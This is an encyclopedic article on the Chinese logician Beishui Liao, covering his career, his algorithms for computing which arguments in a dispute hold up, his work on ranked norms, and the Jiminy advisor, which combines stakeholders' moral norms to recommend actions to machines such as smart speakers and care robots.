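# Beishui Liao: formal argumentation and machine ethics

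## Who is Beishui Liao?

Beishui Liao (廖备水, born in 1970) is a Chinese logician and computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He works on formal argumentation, the study of arguments and the conflicts between them as mathematical objects. From about 2010, many of his papers dealt with how a computer can quickly work out which arguments in a large dispute hold up. Since about 2018 he has also applied this mathematics to machine ethics. The fullest result is the Jiminy advisor, which he designed with coauthors in Luxembourg and Norway. It is a component that recommends actions to a machine by combining the moral views of the parties the machine affects. Liao also writes philosophical essays on machine ethics, including *The Philosophical Foundations, Basic Characteristics and Methods of Machine Ethics*, which appeared in Russian translation in 2025.

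He is Qiushi Distinguished Professor and Director of the Institute of Logic and Cognition at Zhejiang University, according to his staff page, *LIAO Beishui*, dated 1 January 2026. *Qiushi* means "seeking truth" and comes from the university's motto. The page lists his office in the School of Philosophy and gives his research areas as logic in AI, explainable AI and machine ethics.

### Machine ethics, norms and arguments

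Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Liao and Li (2020) discuss a typical case in *基于偏好聚合和论辩推理的道德困境解决方法* (roughly, "a method for resolving moral dilemmas by preference aggregation and argumentation"). Jane, a patient, has an implanted defibrillator, which shocks her heart whenever it detects a life-threatening rhythm. She now has late-stage pancreatic cancer and asks her surgeon to switch the device off so that she can die with dignity. The surgeon refuses, reasoning that this would amount to assisting a suicide.

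Both sides reason from norms, which are rules about what ought to be done, what is permitted, or what counts as what in given circumstances. Liao and Li write a norm as a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the reason and *b* is the conclusion it makes obligatory. Jane's norms lead from her cancer to a dignified death, and from there to switching the device off. The surgeon's norms lead from being Jane's doctor to protecting her life, and from there to leaving the device on. Each chain from a fact to a conclusion is an argument. The two conclusions contradict each other, so each argument attacks the other.

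An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with the attacks between them, drawn as a graph with arrows. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the idea in 1995. Once the graph is on paper the wording of the arguments drops out, and only the arrows matter. Take three arguments in a row:

C → B → A

Suppose that A is "switch the device off, because Jane asked for it", B is "Jane was confused when she asked", and C is "a psychiatrist examined Jane that day and found her lucid". B attacks A, but C defeats B. Nothing attacks C, and B was the only objection to A, so a reasonable person accepts both A and C.

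Now take Jane's argument and the surgeon's, and call them A and B:

A ⇄ B

When arguments A and B attack each other, each defends itself by attacking back, but nobody can accept both. An extension is a set of arguments that can be accepted together under a stated rule. A preferred extension contains no internal conflict, defends each of its members against every attack, and is as large as those two conditions allow. The row of three arguments has one preferred extension, {A, C}. The mutual attack has two, {A} and {B}, and choosing between them requires information that isn't in the graph, such as a ranking of the norms or of the values behind them. Much of Liao's work in ethics is about where that information should come from.

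### From computer science to a school of philosophy

The fullest account of Liao's career is *Beishui Liao*, a biography that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) in Cambridge posted for his 2019 visit. It begins with his 2006 doctorate from Zhejiang University's College of Computer Science and Technology. He comes from Gutian county in Fujian province, according to the author note in Liao and Li's article.

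The earliest papers on his page in the bibliography database dblp, *Bei Shui Liao*, date from 2004 to 2006, around the time of his doctorate. They are mostly about software agents that manage web services and shared computing grids according to explicit policies, and have little to do with philosophy. Ji Gao coauthored nearly all of them. But in 2006 Liao also began to publish with Huaxin Huang, who later became dean of Zhejiang's Faculty of Arts and Humanities, and they wrote together for more than a decade.

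Liao was at the University of Texas at Austin from July 2009 to July 2011. His stay led to papers in 2010 and 2011 on argumentation frameworks that change over time, written with the Texas philosopher Robert C. Koons and with Li Jin, a coauthor from his Zhejiang years. After returning to Hangzhou, he became a doctoral supervisor in 2011, full professor of logic and computer science in 2013 and vice-director of the Institute of Logic and Cognition in 2014, according to LCFI.

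Liao spent July to October 2014 at the University of Brescia in Italy, where the argumentation theorists Pietro Baroni and Massimiliano Giacomin are based. Their first joint article with him came out that year, and it corrects and extends the method that Liao had published with Koons in 2011. So the three may well have been in contact before the visit, perhaps beginning with the correction. They published together again in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

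In 2014 Liao also became a visiting professor at the University of Luxembourg, a post LCFI still listed as current in 2019. He visited Oxford in 2018 and was a visiting fellow at the Leverhulme Centre in July and August 2019, when he was still vice-director of his institute. He was its head by June 2021, when Zhejiang University's *Dialogue@ZJU* (2021) printed extracts from an interview with him and a postdoctoral fellow.

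In 2020 he was a professor in the philosophy department and supervised doctorates in both humanities and computer science. Since 2019 he has also led a Logic, Cognition and Artificial Intelligence research group, funded by a Zhejiang programme that combines brain research and AI. In the 2021 interview he said that the group's theories draw on philosophy, logic and linguistics, and that the group develops algorithms from them for problems in AI.

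### The partnership with Luxembourg

Leendert (Leon) van der Torre is Liao's most important collaborator. He is a professor of computer science at the University of Luxembourg, where he heads the Individual and Collective Reasoning group, and he has worked in AI for more than thirty years. He worked on the logic of norms before turning to argumentation. With the logician David Makinson he developed input/output logic, the source of the (*a*, *b*) notation in Liao and Li's article. In a profile by Luxembourg's national research fund, the FNR, he describes the Jiminy design as an "ethical governor" that combines norms and argumentation.

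The partnership began in 2014, when the FNR approved a small grant of 99,000 euros for an exchange project between Liao and van der Torre. The project, "Formal Models for Uncertain Argumentation from Text", ran from May 2014 to April 2018. The two men wanted to find formal models for arguments in ordinary language, where it is often unclear what someone is claiming or how sure they are of it. Liao explained in FNR's *When computers start understanding misunderstandings*, an article from the fund's 2018 annual report, that his group had efficient methods for computing which arguments are acceptable, while van der Torre's had done basic research on uncertainty and on connecting logic with natural language.

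Liao claims rather less than the article's title suggests. He describes theory and algorithms that "lay a good foundation" for formalising and evaluating uncertain arguments, which is far from a computer that understands misunderstandings.

A second project, MIREL ("Mining and Reasoning with Legal Texts"), ran alongside the first. It was a European Union network on the formal treatment of legal documents. The University of Luxembourg coordinated it from January 2016 to December 2019, and Zhejiang was one of its sixteen international participants, according to a summary on ZLAIRE's page *Joint research with LCFI* (2019). The two projects let Liao and van der Torre visit each other's universities throughout 2015–2018, and Zhejiang made van der Torre a guest professor.

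Nearly all of this comes from the universities and the funder, who naturally present it as a success. The publication record is better evidence, and it supports their account. The earliest paper dblp lists by both Liao and van der Torre dates from 2014. Baroni and Giacomin are also coauthors, so the Brescia and Luxembourg connections overlapped from the start. By 2024, dblp listed seventeen journal and conference papers coauthored by Liao and van der Torre.

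In 2019 the two announced a joint laboratory, ZLAIRE. The launch notice, ZLAIRE's *The outcome of a successful story!*, gives its full name as the "Zhejiang University – University of Luxembourg Joint Laboratory on AIs, Robotics and Reasoning". By the time the universities formally inaugurated it on 6 December 2021, in an online ceremony with over thirty delegates, the second half of the name had become "Advanced Intelligent Systems and REasoning". The delay of more than two years was probably at least partly administrative, since the universities signed their memorandum of understanding and a student exchange agreement only in May 2021. Zhejiang University's (2021) report on the ceremony names Liao as co-director.

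ZLAIRE's *About us* describes the laboratory's general goal as investigating and shaping the interaction between humans and AI. Its research directions range from the theory of intelligent systems, which includes the ethics of intelligent beings, to social robotics and logistics. Cambridge became a third partner early on, through a joint project between Liao's research group and the Leverhulme Centre that started in 2019 with funds from Zhejiang. ZLAIRE's *Joint research with LCFI* announced that van der Torre and his colleague Livio Robaldo would travel to Cambridge with Liao that July to set up the project. The ZLAIRE news page also lists a workshop at the centre on cross-cultural trust in AI.

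Since then, the laboratory's visible output has been mostly meetings and publications. Its main event is a yearly workshop, Logics for New-Generation Artificial Intelligence, part of a research project of the same name that Zhejiang led from 2021 to 2025 with support from the National Social Science Foundation of China. The project aimed to develop logics for reasoning with incomplete information, including formal argumentation, and to apply them to causes, norms and values. Liao, Markovich and Wáng (2022) edited the volume *Logics for New-Generation AI*. The fifth workshop was set for Luxembourg on 1–4 December 2025, with Liao and van der Torre among its four organisers, according to EasyChair's *LNGAI2025*. Luxembourg's robotics laboratory also takes part in ZLAIRE, and AI Robolab's *Zhejiang University, Hangzhou (China)* mentions events, seminars, project proposals and papers with Liao's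 institute.

The third key collaborator is Marija Slavkovik, an AI researcher at the University of Bergen in Norway, who wrote the Jiminy papers with Liao and van der Torre. LCFI's biography lists no visit to Bergen, so there is no clear sign that this collaboration grew out of a research stay, as the others did. A smaller link to Bergen is the story of Jane and her defibrillator, which Liao and Li took from an online collection of dilemmas on the university's website.

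### Conferences, journals and committees

Liao has worked hard to build a community for his subject, especially in China. Hangzhou hosted the first Chinese Conference on Logic and Argumentation (CLAR) in April 2016 and the second in June 2018. Liao edited the proceedings of both with Thomas Ågotnes and Yì N. Wáng. The organisers had dropped "Chinese" from the name by the third conference, held online in 2020, according to the *academic activities* page of one of its programme chairs. It ran on the same dates as a set of logic and AI conferences that Zhejiang hosted.

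Outside China, he was one of five editors of the proceedings of PRIMA 2019, a conference on multi-agent systems (groups of interacting software agents) held in Turin that October. He had published in its proceedings in 2006, the year of his doctorate. He also wrote up a 2015 workshop on the present and future of formal argumentation with van der Torre, Giacomin and the logician Dov Gabbay. The workshop took place at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The same four published a longer manifesto in 2018.

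His standing roles come from the biographies of 2019 and 2021, and some of them may have ended since.

| Role | Held | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Standing member of China's national committee for the logic of science | since 2014 | LCFI, 2019 |
| Member of the IEEE P7000 working group | since 2017 | LCFI, 2019 |
| Steering committee for deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission (DEON conferences) | since 2018 | LCFI, 2019; Zhejiang University, 2021 |
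| Representative for Asian affairs at IfCoLog, a federation for computational logic | since 2019 | LCFI, 2019; Zhejiang University, 2021 |
| Editorial boards of *Argument & Computation* and the *Journal of Applied Logics* | by 2019 | LCFI, 2019; Zhejiang University, 2021 |
| Editor of the "AI Logic" corner of the *Journal of Logic and Computation* | by 2021 | Zhejiang University, 2021 |
| Steering committees of COMMA (computational models of argument) and AWPL (philosophical logic in Asia) | by 2021 | Zhejiang University, 2021 |

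Most of these are what one would expect of a senior logician, but the P7000 group is an exception. The IEEE, the international engineers' association, set it up to write a standard for dealing with ethical concerns while a system is being designed, and its members worked on a procedure for engineers rather than on theorems. Liao joined in 2017, the year before his first papers on machine ethics appeared as preprints. He wrote one with van der Torre and Slavkovik and the other with the American researchers Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson.

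## How did Liao come from computing arguments to machine ethics?

Liao worked on software agents that follow rules before he worked on algorithms for argumentation, and the algorithms grew partly out of a problem with those agents. He continued to publish on argumentation after turning to ethics around 2018. The online bibliography dblp lists his argumentation papers for every year from 2019 to 2024, and another, CSAuthors, adds two from 2025.

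### Agents with duties

In the mid-2000s Liao worked on programs that act for their owners in "virtual organisations", loose alliances whose business needs keep changing. Liao and Gao (2005), in *A Model of Multi-agent System Based on Policies and Contracts*, proposed to steer such programs with policies. The alliance's administrators would set the duties and rights of each role, and each program's owner would add further policies. The paper cites "Deontic logic", the 1951 article with which Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern logic of obligation. It also cites three papers that van der Torre had coauthored. He and Liao first published together nine years after the 2005 paper.

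In *ANGLE*, Liao and Huang (2010) then designed an "autonomous, normative and guidable" agent. It keeps track of what it believes, wants and intends, takes policies and contracts into account, and uses argumentation to decide what to do. Its rules and observations may be incomplete or contradict each other. They may also change at any time, so arguments the agent built earlier can stop holding.

These norms were business policies and contract terms, so this wasn't yet machine ethics. But Liao was already working on the situation his later ethical work deals with, in which a machine has to act even though several parties have given it conflicting rules.

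### Recomputing only what has changed

An agent like ANGLE has to recompute which arguments hold whenever its knowledge changes. This takes a lot of computation, because most kinds of extension have no known algorithm that stays fast as the graph grows. In the five-page *Dynamics of Argumentation Systems*, Liao, Jin and Koons (2010) cite ANGLE as a system with changing arguments and outline a remedy. The full version followed in *Dynamics of argumentation systems* (2011).

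They call the remedy the division-based method. It relies on directionality, which means that whether an argument holds depends only on its attackers, their attackers, and so on back along the arrows, so a change can only spread forwards.

Suppose someone is planning a party. A is "one forecast is for a dry day", B is "another forecast is for rain", C is "hold the party in the garden", and D is "hire a hall, because the garden is unsuitable".

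A ⇄ B → C → D

This graph has two preferred extensions, {A, C} (a garden party if it stays dry) and {B, D} (a hall if it rains). Then the host learns that builders have dug up the lawn. This new argument, E, attacks C, and the method handles it in four steps.

1. Follow the arrows forward from the change. They lead from E to C and D, so these three form the affected part. A and B are unaffected. B attacks C from outside the affected part, so B is the "conditioning" part.
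2. Keep the old results for the unaffected part, {A} and {B}.
3. Work out the affected part once for each of these results. If A holds, B fails, but E still defeats C, so D and E hold. If B holds, C has two successful attackers, and again D and E hold.
4. Join the pieces. The new preferred extensions are {A, D, E} and {B, D, E}.

The host should hire a hall whatever the weather, and the method reaches this conclusion without re-evaluating the forecasters' dispute. It handles removals in the same way. If the builders repair the lawn and E disappears, it re-evaluates only C and D. This time the result depends on the conditioning argument, B. C holds if B fails, and D holds if B holds.

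With five arguments, the method saves little work. In a large graph, the saving depends on where the change falls. Finding the affected part is quick because it only requires following arrows, but a new argument against A would also reach B, C and D, so the method would save nothing. Liao and colleagues call it more efficient in most cases. It is also more general than earlier methods. It allows any number of arguments and attacks to be added or removed at once, whereas the closest earlier method, by Claudette Cayrol and colleagues, dealt with one new argument that had a single link to the old ones.

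The 2011 article gives a proof for four kinds of extension, including preferred extensions and the "ideal" extension, which is the largest self-defending set contained in every preferred extension. It leaves out stable extensions, which don't respect directionality. A stable extension has no internal conflict and attacks every argument outside it. If the party graph gains an argument that attacks only itself, no stable extension remains, so the results for A and B are lost even though the new argument attacks neither of them.

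*On topology-related properties of abstract argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Giacomin and Liao, 2014) corrected "a flawed claim" in the 2011 article and extended the method, with new results for stable and ideal extensions. The flawed claim was probably about ideal extensions, since the original proof had covered those but not stable ones. The correction did not invalidate the division itself. Baroni, Giacomin and Liao later wrote a handbook chapter on how far one can evaluate argumentation frameworks piece by piece.

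Liao's 2014 book, *Efficient Computation of Argumentation Semantics*, presents the method along with two others. One divides graphs that don't change into layers and works through them in order. The other is for people who only want to know about certain arguments. For example, someone who asks only whether the garden party is on can ignore D, because D has no influence on C. The book tests these two methods empirically, but gives only a worked example for changing graphs.

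The methods found some use. One entry in *System Descriptions of the First International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (2015), a collection about programs that compute extensions, cites the book and five of Liao's papers. The entry's funding from Zhejiang's natural science foundation suggests that people close to Liao wrote the program. Splitting, a related technique, also cuts a graph in two and solves one part after the other. *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports* (2026) applies it to graphs where arguments can attack jointly or support each other, and cites the 2014 correction.

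### Three ways to obey ranked orders

Norms returned to the centre of Liao's work after he began to collaborate with van der Torre. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2019, asked what someone ought to do when norms conflict but some outrank others. Their main example is a puzzle from the philosopher John Horty. A corporal has three superiors, who have issued three orders:

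- The Captain, who dislikes the cold: in winter, turn the heating on (rank 1, the weakest).
- The Major, who wants to save energy: in winter, keep the window shut (rank 2).
- The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm: if the heating is on, open the window (rank 3, the strongest).

It is winter. The paper compares three procedures for deriving the corporal's duties, all of which come from earlier literature.

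Greedy always applies the strongest norm whose condition already holds, unless the result would contradict something already settled. At first the heating is off, so only the Captain's and the Major's orders can be applied. Greedy applies the Major's order first because it is stronger, and the window stays shut. It then applies the Captain's order, and the heating goes on. This meets the condition of the Colonel's order, but Greedy can't apply it because the window has to stay shut.

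Reduction starts from a guess about the final outcome and then checks it. The guess "heating on, window open" meets the conditions of all three orders. Reduction then treats the three as unconditional and runs Greedy on them. The Colonel's order now goes first and opens the window, the Major's fails, and the Captain's turns the heating on. This result matches the guess, so Reduction accepts it. The guess "heating on, window shut" leads to the same calculation, which opens the window, so that guess fails.

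Optimization goes through the norms from strongest to weakest and keeps each one that is compatible with those it has already kept. It keeps the Colonel's order, which has no effect while the heating is off, and then the Major's. It drops the Captain's order because adding it would turn the heating on, and the window would then have to be both open and shut. The corporal's only remaining duty is to keep the window shut.

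| Procedure | The corporal's duties | Whose order the corporal breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heating on, window shut | The Colonel's |
| Reduction | Heating on, window open | The Major's |
| Optimization | Window shut | The Captain's |

For machine ethics, this means that agreeing on the norms and their order of importance does not settle a machine's duties. In the puzzle nobody disputes either, yet each procedure breaks a different officer's order. Greedy even breaks the most important of the three. It turns the heating on to obey the least important order, and so creates the situation that the Colonel wanted to regulate. Anyone who builds such a machine therefore has to choose a procedure as well as a ranking, and the choice of procedure also has moral consequences.

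Liao and colleagues don't claim that any of the three is the right logic. They also set aside the natural objection that the Colonel would want the heating off if the window has to stay shut, because only explicit orders count in their framework.

The paper adds a translation into argumentation, with chains of norms as the arguments, as in Jane's case. One chain runs from winter to the heating and on to the open window, and another runs from winter straight to the shut window. They attack each other, and the winner depends on how one measures a chain's strength. Under the "last link" principle, a chain is as strong as its final norm, so the first chain wins by 3 to 2 and the window opens. Under the "weakest link" principle, a chain is as strong as its weakest norm, leaving out norms the two chains share, so the first chain loses by 1 to 2 and the window stays shut. Under both principles,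 nothing defeats the argument for turning the heating on.

Liao and his co-authors proved that these matches hold in general. With stable extensions, last link gives the same duties as Reduction, and weakest link gives the same duties as Greedy. They acknowledge that the second result corresponds to a 2016 theorem by Anthony Young and colleagues. Matching Optimization requires weakest link plus some extra defeats. In the puzzle, the argument for the shut window must also defeat the argument for the heating, because the heating norm is the weakest in the losing chain.

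The proofs require a strict ranking with no ties, which is a serious restriction for ethics because people often regard two duties as equally important. The paper's counterexample with ties can be put in everyday terms. One norm requires a visit to Ann, and another of equal rank requires a visit to Ben. Two stronger norms, also equal to each other, forbid visiting Ben if one visits Ann and visiting Ann if one visits Ben. Greedy gives two possible outcomes, visiting only Ann or visiting only Ben. Weakest link also allows visiting both, which breaks both stronger norms.

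Even without ties, Reduction can also give several answers or none. In one of the paper's examples, it gives no answer for a set of only six norms. Reduction and Optimization also take a lot of computation for large sets of norms. Greedy takes little, so it is the easiest to build into a machine, but it is also the procedure that made the corporal disobey the Colonel.

In all of this work, the ranks are given in advance. In the corporal example they come from the military hierarchy, but moral norms have no such hierarchy. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) cites the work on Greedy but derives the order from properties of the norms and arguments themselves. Liao's own next step was to take priorities from the judgements of ethicists.

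### A care robot that gives its reasons

Liao moved into machine ethics in a paper with Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018, published in a journal in 2021). The Andersons and a colleague had already designed a "value-driven agent", a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot could choose an action but couldn't explain the choice. The paper rebuilt the robot's decisions as arguments.

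In the paper's main example it is time for the patient's medicine. The robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The robot scores each possible action on seven duties, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction. Two of its six actions, reminding the patient again and trying to engage the patient, satisfy no duty and drop out. The other four differ on only four of the duties:

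| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Return to standby | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions in pairs instead of adding up their scores. It uses a principle with ten clauses, which a program had derived from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. Under one clause, an action beats another if it is at least one point better at preventing harm and at most two points worse at doing good, with limits on two other duties that make no difference here. Warning beats charging under this clause because it is two points better at preventing harm and equal at doing good. It also beats standby because it is two points better at preventing harm and two points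 worse at doing good, the most the clause allows. Warning beats notifying under a different clause, because the only difference between them is that warning shows more respect for the patient's autonomy.

Liao and the Andersons turn this into ten arguments. Four of them support an action, such as "the consequences of warning are acceptable, so warn". The other six come from the comparisons, such as "the consequences of warning are acceptable and outrank those of charging, so those of charging are not acceptable". That argument attacks the argument for charging. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, and the graph has a single extension, which contains the argument for warning and the three arguments that rank its consequences above those of the other actions.

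To find out why the robot didn't charge its battery, one follows the arrow back to the attacking argument and reads its premises: preventing harm mattered more than staying ready, even if the patient lost some autonomy. Doing good plays no part in the explanation because both actions score −1 on it. Critics, and perhaps patients, can also object to the specific clause behind the decision, which puts no limit on the loss of autonomy. Within the robot's scale, a one-point gain in preventing harm can justify any loss of autonomy.

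A second set of arguments checks the robot's perceptions, which the original design treated as facts. Suppose the sensors report both a low and a full battery, along with a battery fault. The report of a full battery rules out a low one only if the battery is working normally. The fault defeats that assumption, so the robot concludes that the battery is low rather than full. The need to charge is now greater, but the comparisons between the actions don't change, and the robot still warns the patient.

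These arguments change with the situation, which is the problem ANGLE had raised eight years earlier. For large graphs, Liao and colleagues refer to the 2011 division method and the 2014 book, which connects the ethical work to the earlier algorithms.

The paper proves that the argument graph yields exactly the actions the robot's own procedure would select, including when several actions tie for first. The explanations are therefore faithful to how the robot decides, but they can't show that its scores or its principle are right. The paper also leaves for future work the link between each clause and the cases behind it. Someone would need that link to ask why harm outranks readiness.

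Nobody tested the explanations on patients, carers or other users. The authors expect that people will be more likely to trust robots that can argue for their actions. They cite a 1995 study in which justifications changed users' attitudes to expert systems more than other kinds of explanation did, but this is weak evidence about care robots. They also object that some readers will always find a logical proof opaque, though the same could be true of a graph whose arguments rest on rows of seven numbers.

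Liao has also studied explanation within argumentation theory, where an extension shows which arguments are accepted but not why. He and van der Torre wrote *Defense semantics of argumentation* (2017), on encoding the reasons for accepting an argument, followed by conference papers on "explanation semantics" in 2020 and "attack-defense semantics" in 2024. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) cites the 2020 and 2024 papers.

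## How does the Jiminy advisor settle moral disagreement?

A machine in someone's home has several stakeholders, including its owner, its manufacturer and the legal system, and their moral views can conflict. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2019, first circulated in 2018), Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre proposed combining these views through a "moral council" inside the machine, where each stakeholder has a software stand-in, or avatar, to argue for it. Jiminy is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience.

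Liao and his co-authors wanted neither a majority vote nor a fixed ranking, such as one that always puts the law above the user. Alcaraz (2026) points out in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a Luxembourg doctoral thesis that van der Torre supervised, that a vote wastes information. If the stakeholders judge separately, one who has a very relevant argument can't share it with the others, who might have changed their minds. Always putting the law first is also a problem, because few people would buy a device that reported every offence they committed.

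### From ranking values to ranking stakeholders

In the 2019 paper's example, a smart home detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell only the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. Under the family's norms, the parents should be told and the police should then stay out of it. The manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy. Under the law's norms, a minor's smoking is illegal and the police should know about illegal behaviour. The argument graph has two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against.

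To choose between the extensions, Liao and colleagues assumed a ranking of values with legality at the top and health at the bottom, and compared the values behind each. Under their "democratic" principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. Only the case for calling the police includes legality, so the house calls the police. Under their "elitist" principle, one set is at least as good as another if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other set. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie, and agreeing on a ranking doesn't settle what to do, as with the corporal's orders.

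Liao and his co-authors expected certification authorities to supply the ranking when approving a product, but they also listed its origin as an open problem. Fairness was another open problem, because a user who writes norms after seeing everyone else's might gain an advantage.

Pere Pardo of the University of Luxembourg then joined the three authors for a much longer version, *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023). This version drops the general ranking of values because the stakeholders may never agree on one. It first tries to resolve a dilemma by combining the stakeholders' arguments and norms. If that fails, it ranks the stakeholders themselves, using rules that depend on the situation.

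Often there is no disagreement to settle. Suppose the system that runs a hospital building detects ordinary smoke and can either sound the alarm or alert the nurses' station. If all the stakeholders' norms favour the alarm, Jiminy recommends it.

### Three kinds of norm

The 2023 paper distinguishes three kinds of norm:

- Regulative norms create obligations, such as "a device that collects user data should protect its users' privacy".
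- Constitutive norms say what counts as what, such as "being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business legally in Norway".
- Permissive norms state exceptions. For example, a professional who owes clients confidentiality may break it when they are a danger to themselves or others.

Constitutive norms take priority over regulative ones. Otherwise a machine could conclude that something is true merely because it ought to be. Permissive norms also take priority over regulative ones, since an exception is useless if the general rule can defeat it. Observed facts rank above both constitutive and regulative norms. Two obligations have equal priority unless a ranking rule places one above the other.

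An argument can chain several constitutive norms together, but it ends as soon as it reaches an obligation or a permission. Jane's argument about her defibrillator, which leads from one obligation to another, would therefore need rewriting. Liao and colleagues ban chains like hers because they lead to well-known paradoxes and take more computation.

### The smart speaker, level by level

The paper's main example is a smart speaker that has recorded signs of a danger that could cost many lives. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The three stakeholders supply six norms:

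| Stakeholder | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the device | Comply with the law |
| Law | The manufacturer does business legally in Norway | Comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |
| User | The device collects user data | Protect privacy |
| User | The device finds a threat | Report the threat |
| Manufacturer | The device finds a threat | Collect data without permission |
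| Manufacturer | The manufacturer is registered in Norway | This counts as doing business legally in Norway |

The last norm is constitutive and the others are regulative. The authors also specify which conclusions are contrary to which:

- Comply with the law ⇄ Protect privacy
- Protect privacy ⇄ Collect data without permission
- Collect data without permission ⇄ Comply with the GDPR
- Collect data without permission → Comply with the law
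- Protect privacy → Report the threat

Jiminy works through up to four levels. At each one it computes the preferred extensions and checks whether the obligations in them conflict.

At level 1, Jiminy considers each stakeholder's norms separately. The law's norms lead to an obligation to comply with the law. Its GDPR norm has no effect yet, because only the manufacturer's norms can establish that the company does business legally in Norway. The user's norms support both privacy and reporting, but privacy defeats reporting. The manufacturer's norms lead to an obligation to collect data. Each of the three remaining obligations conflicts with the other two.

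At level 2, Jiminy pools all these arguments into one graph, which has two preferred extensions. In one, collecting data defeats both privacy and "comply with the law". Since privacy is defeated, nothing defeats reporting, so the device should collect data and report the threat. In the other, privacy defeats all the other obligations, so "comply with the law" appears in neither extension.

At level 3, Jiminy can combine different stakeholders' norms in a single argument. The manufacturer's registration counts as doing business legally in Norway, and the law's norm then requires compliance with the GDPR. This new argument attacks collecting data, and so defends "comply with the law" against it. Pooling the norms makes the disagreement worse, as there are now three preferred extensions instead of two, and five conflicting pairs of obligations instead of two.

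**Level 4: ranking rules.** Jiminy now adds three rules of its own:

- If the device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer.
- If there is a critical danger, the law outranks the user.
- If there is no critical danger, the user outranks the law.

Here the law outranks the other two stakeholders. Privacy can no longer defeat "comply with the law", and the attack from collecting data is reversed. The GDPR argument also defeats collecting data, even though it rests partly on the manufacturer's norm, because the comparison leaves out any stakeholder that both arguments share. This leaves one extension.

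| Level | Obligations that can be accepted together |
|---|---|
| 1 | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
| 2 | {collect data, report} or {protect privacy} |
| 3 | {comply with the law, report, comply with the GDPR} or {collect data, report} or {protect privacy, comply with the GDPR} |
| 4 | {comply with the law, report, comply with the GDPR} |

The speaker therefore obeys the law, reports the threat and complies with the GDPR, overriding the user's privacy norm. But the duty to report also came from the user. The law's norms in this example don't cover reporting threats, and they matter only because they defeat the privacy norm that would have blocked the report.

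The ranking rules can also produce a recommendation that was not among the existing options. One variant of the example omits the GDPR norm, which leaves only the two extensions from level 2. At level 4, Jiminy then recommends complying with the law and reporting the threat, a combination that neither extension contained.

In another variant, level 3 is enough to settle the disagreement. This variant replaces the GDPR norm with a permission for a company that does business legally in Norway to leave users' privacy unprotected. Levels 1 and 2 stay the same, because the law's norms still can't establish that the company does business there. At level 3, the permission takes effect and defeats the arguments for privacy and for collecting data. In the one remaining extension, the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat, so Jiminy doesn't have to rank the stakeholders.

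### What counts as a contradiction

The paper includes a ranking rule for when there is no danger, but doesn't work through that case. The following calculation uses the paper's definitions but does not appear in it.

If the speaker has established that there is no critical danger, and everything else stays the same, the norms on reporting and collecting data no longer apply. Three obligations remain: comply with the law, protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. The only conflict is between the law and privacy, and it persists through the first three levels. At level 4 the user outranks the law, so privacy defeats "comply with the law", which Jiminy rejects. Nothing attacks the GDPR argument, so the speaker should protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

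This result is strange for an ordinary day on which nothing has happened. The GDPR is a law, and protecting users' privacy would normally be a way of obeying it. The dilemma arises because the list of contraries treats legal compliance and privacy as incompatible in every situation. Without that pair, the three obligations would be compatible.

Removing the same pair also changes the outcome of the original case, in which there is a danger, even though the norms and ranking rules are unchanged. The law and GDPR arguments still defeat collecting data at level 4, but nothing now defeats privacy, and privacy defeats reporting. The speaker would obey the law, comply with the GDPR and protect privacy, but it would not report a threat to many lives.

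Liao and colleagues say they aim only to build a system in which people can specify and discuss the stakeholders' recommendations, not to solve the speaker's dilemma. So an odd entry in an example doesn't refute the design, but it does show that the list of contraries can matter as much as the norms. The stakeholders share a single list, so none of them can correct it by changing their own norms.

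### Explaining the result and building Jiminy in

Jiminy explains a recommendation by tracing it back through the graph, much as the care robot did. If the user asks why the speaker reported the threat, the explanation starts with the argument from the user's own norm on reporting. Only the privacy argument attacked it, and the argument "comply with the law" defeated the privacy argument. The privacy argument could not defeat the legal one in return because the danger had triggered the rule that puts the law above the user. A user who objects can see from this which rule to challenge. As with the care robot, Liao and his co-authors report no test of whether people find such explanations helpful.

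Designers can build Jiminy into a machine in two ways. If the machine has no moral reasoning of its own, Jiminy acts as a governor and rules out any of the planner's proposed actions that the argumentation doesn't recommend. If the machine does reason about ethics, Jiminy acts as an adviser. The designers can then hand certain sensitive situations over to Jiminy entirely, or let the machine's own ethical reasoner join the council as another stakeholder. In either case, Liao and colleagues suggest that users could have a switch to turn Jiminy off, but they don't discuss what this would mean for the law's place on the council.

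### Objections and replies

Jiminy can only handle situations that the stakeholders have foreseen, because a norm can apply only if it mentions the relevant facts. Liao and colleagues reply that people also sometimes discover only afterwards that they acted wrongly, and that legislators can't predict every danger. When a new problem appears, someone can amend the norms, as with the law. This reply is reasonable, but courts can also interpret an old law in a new case, whereas Jiminy can't handle the case until someone amends its norms.

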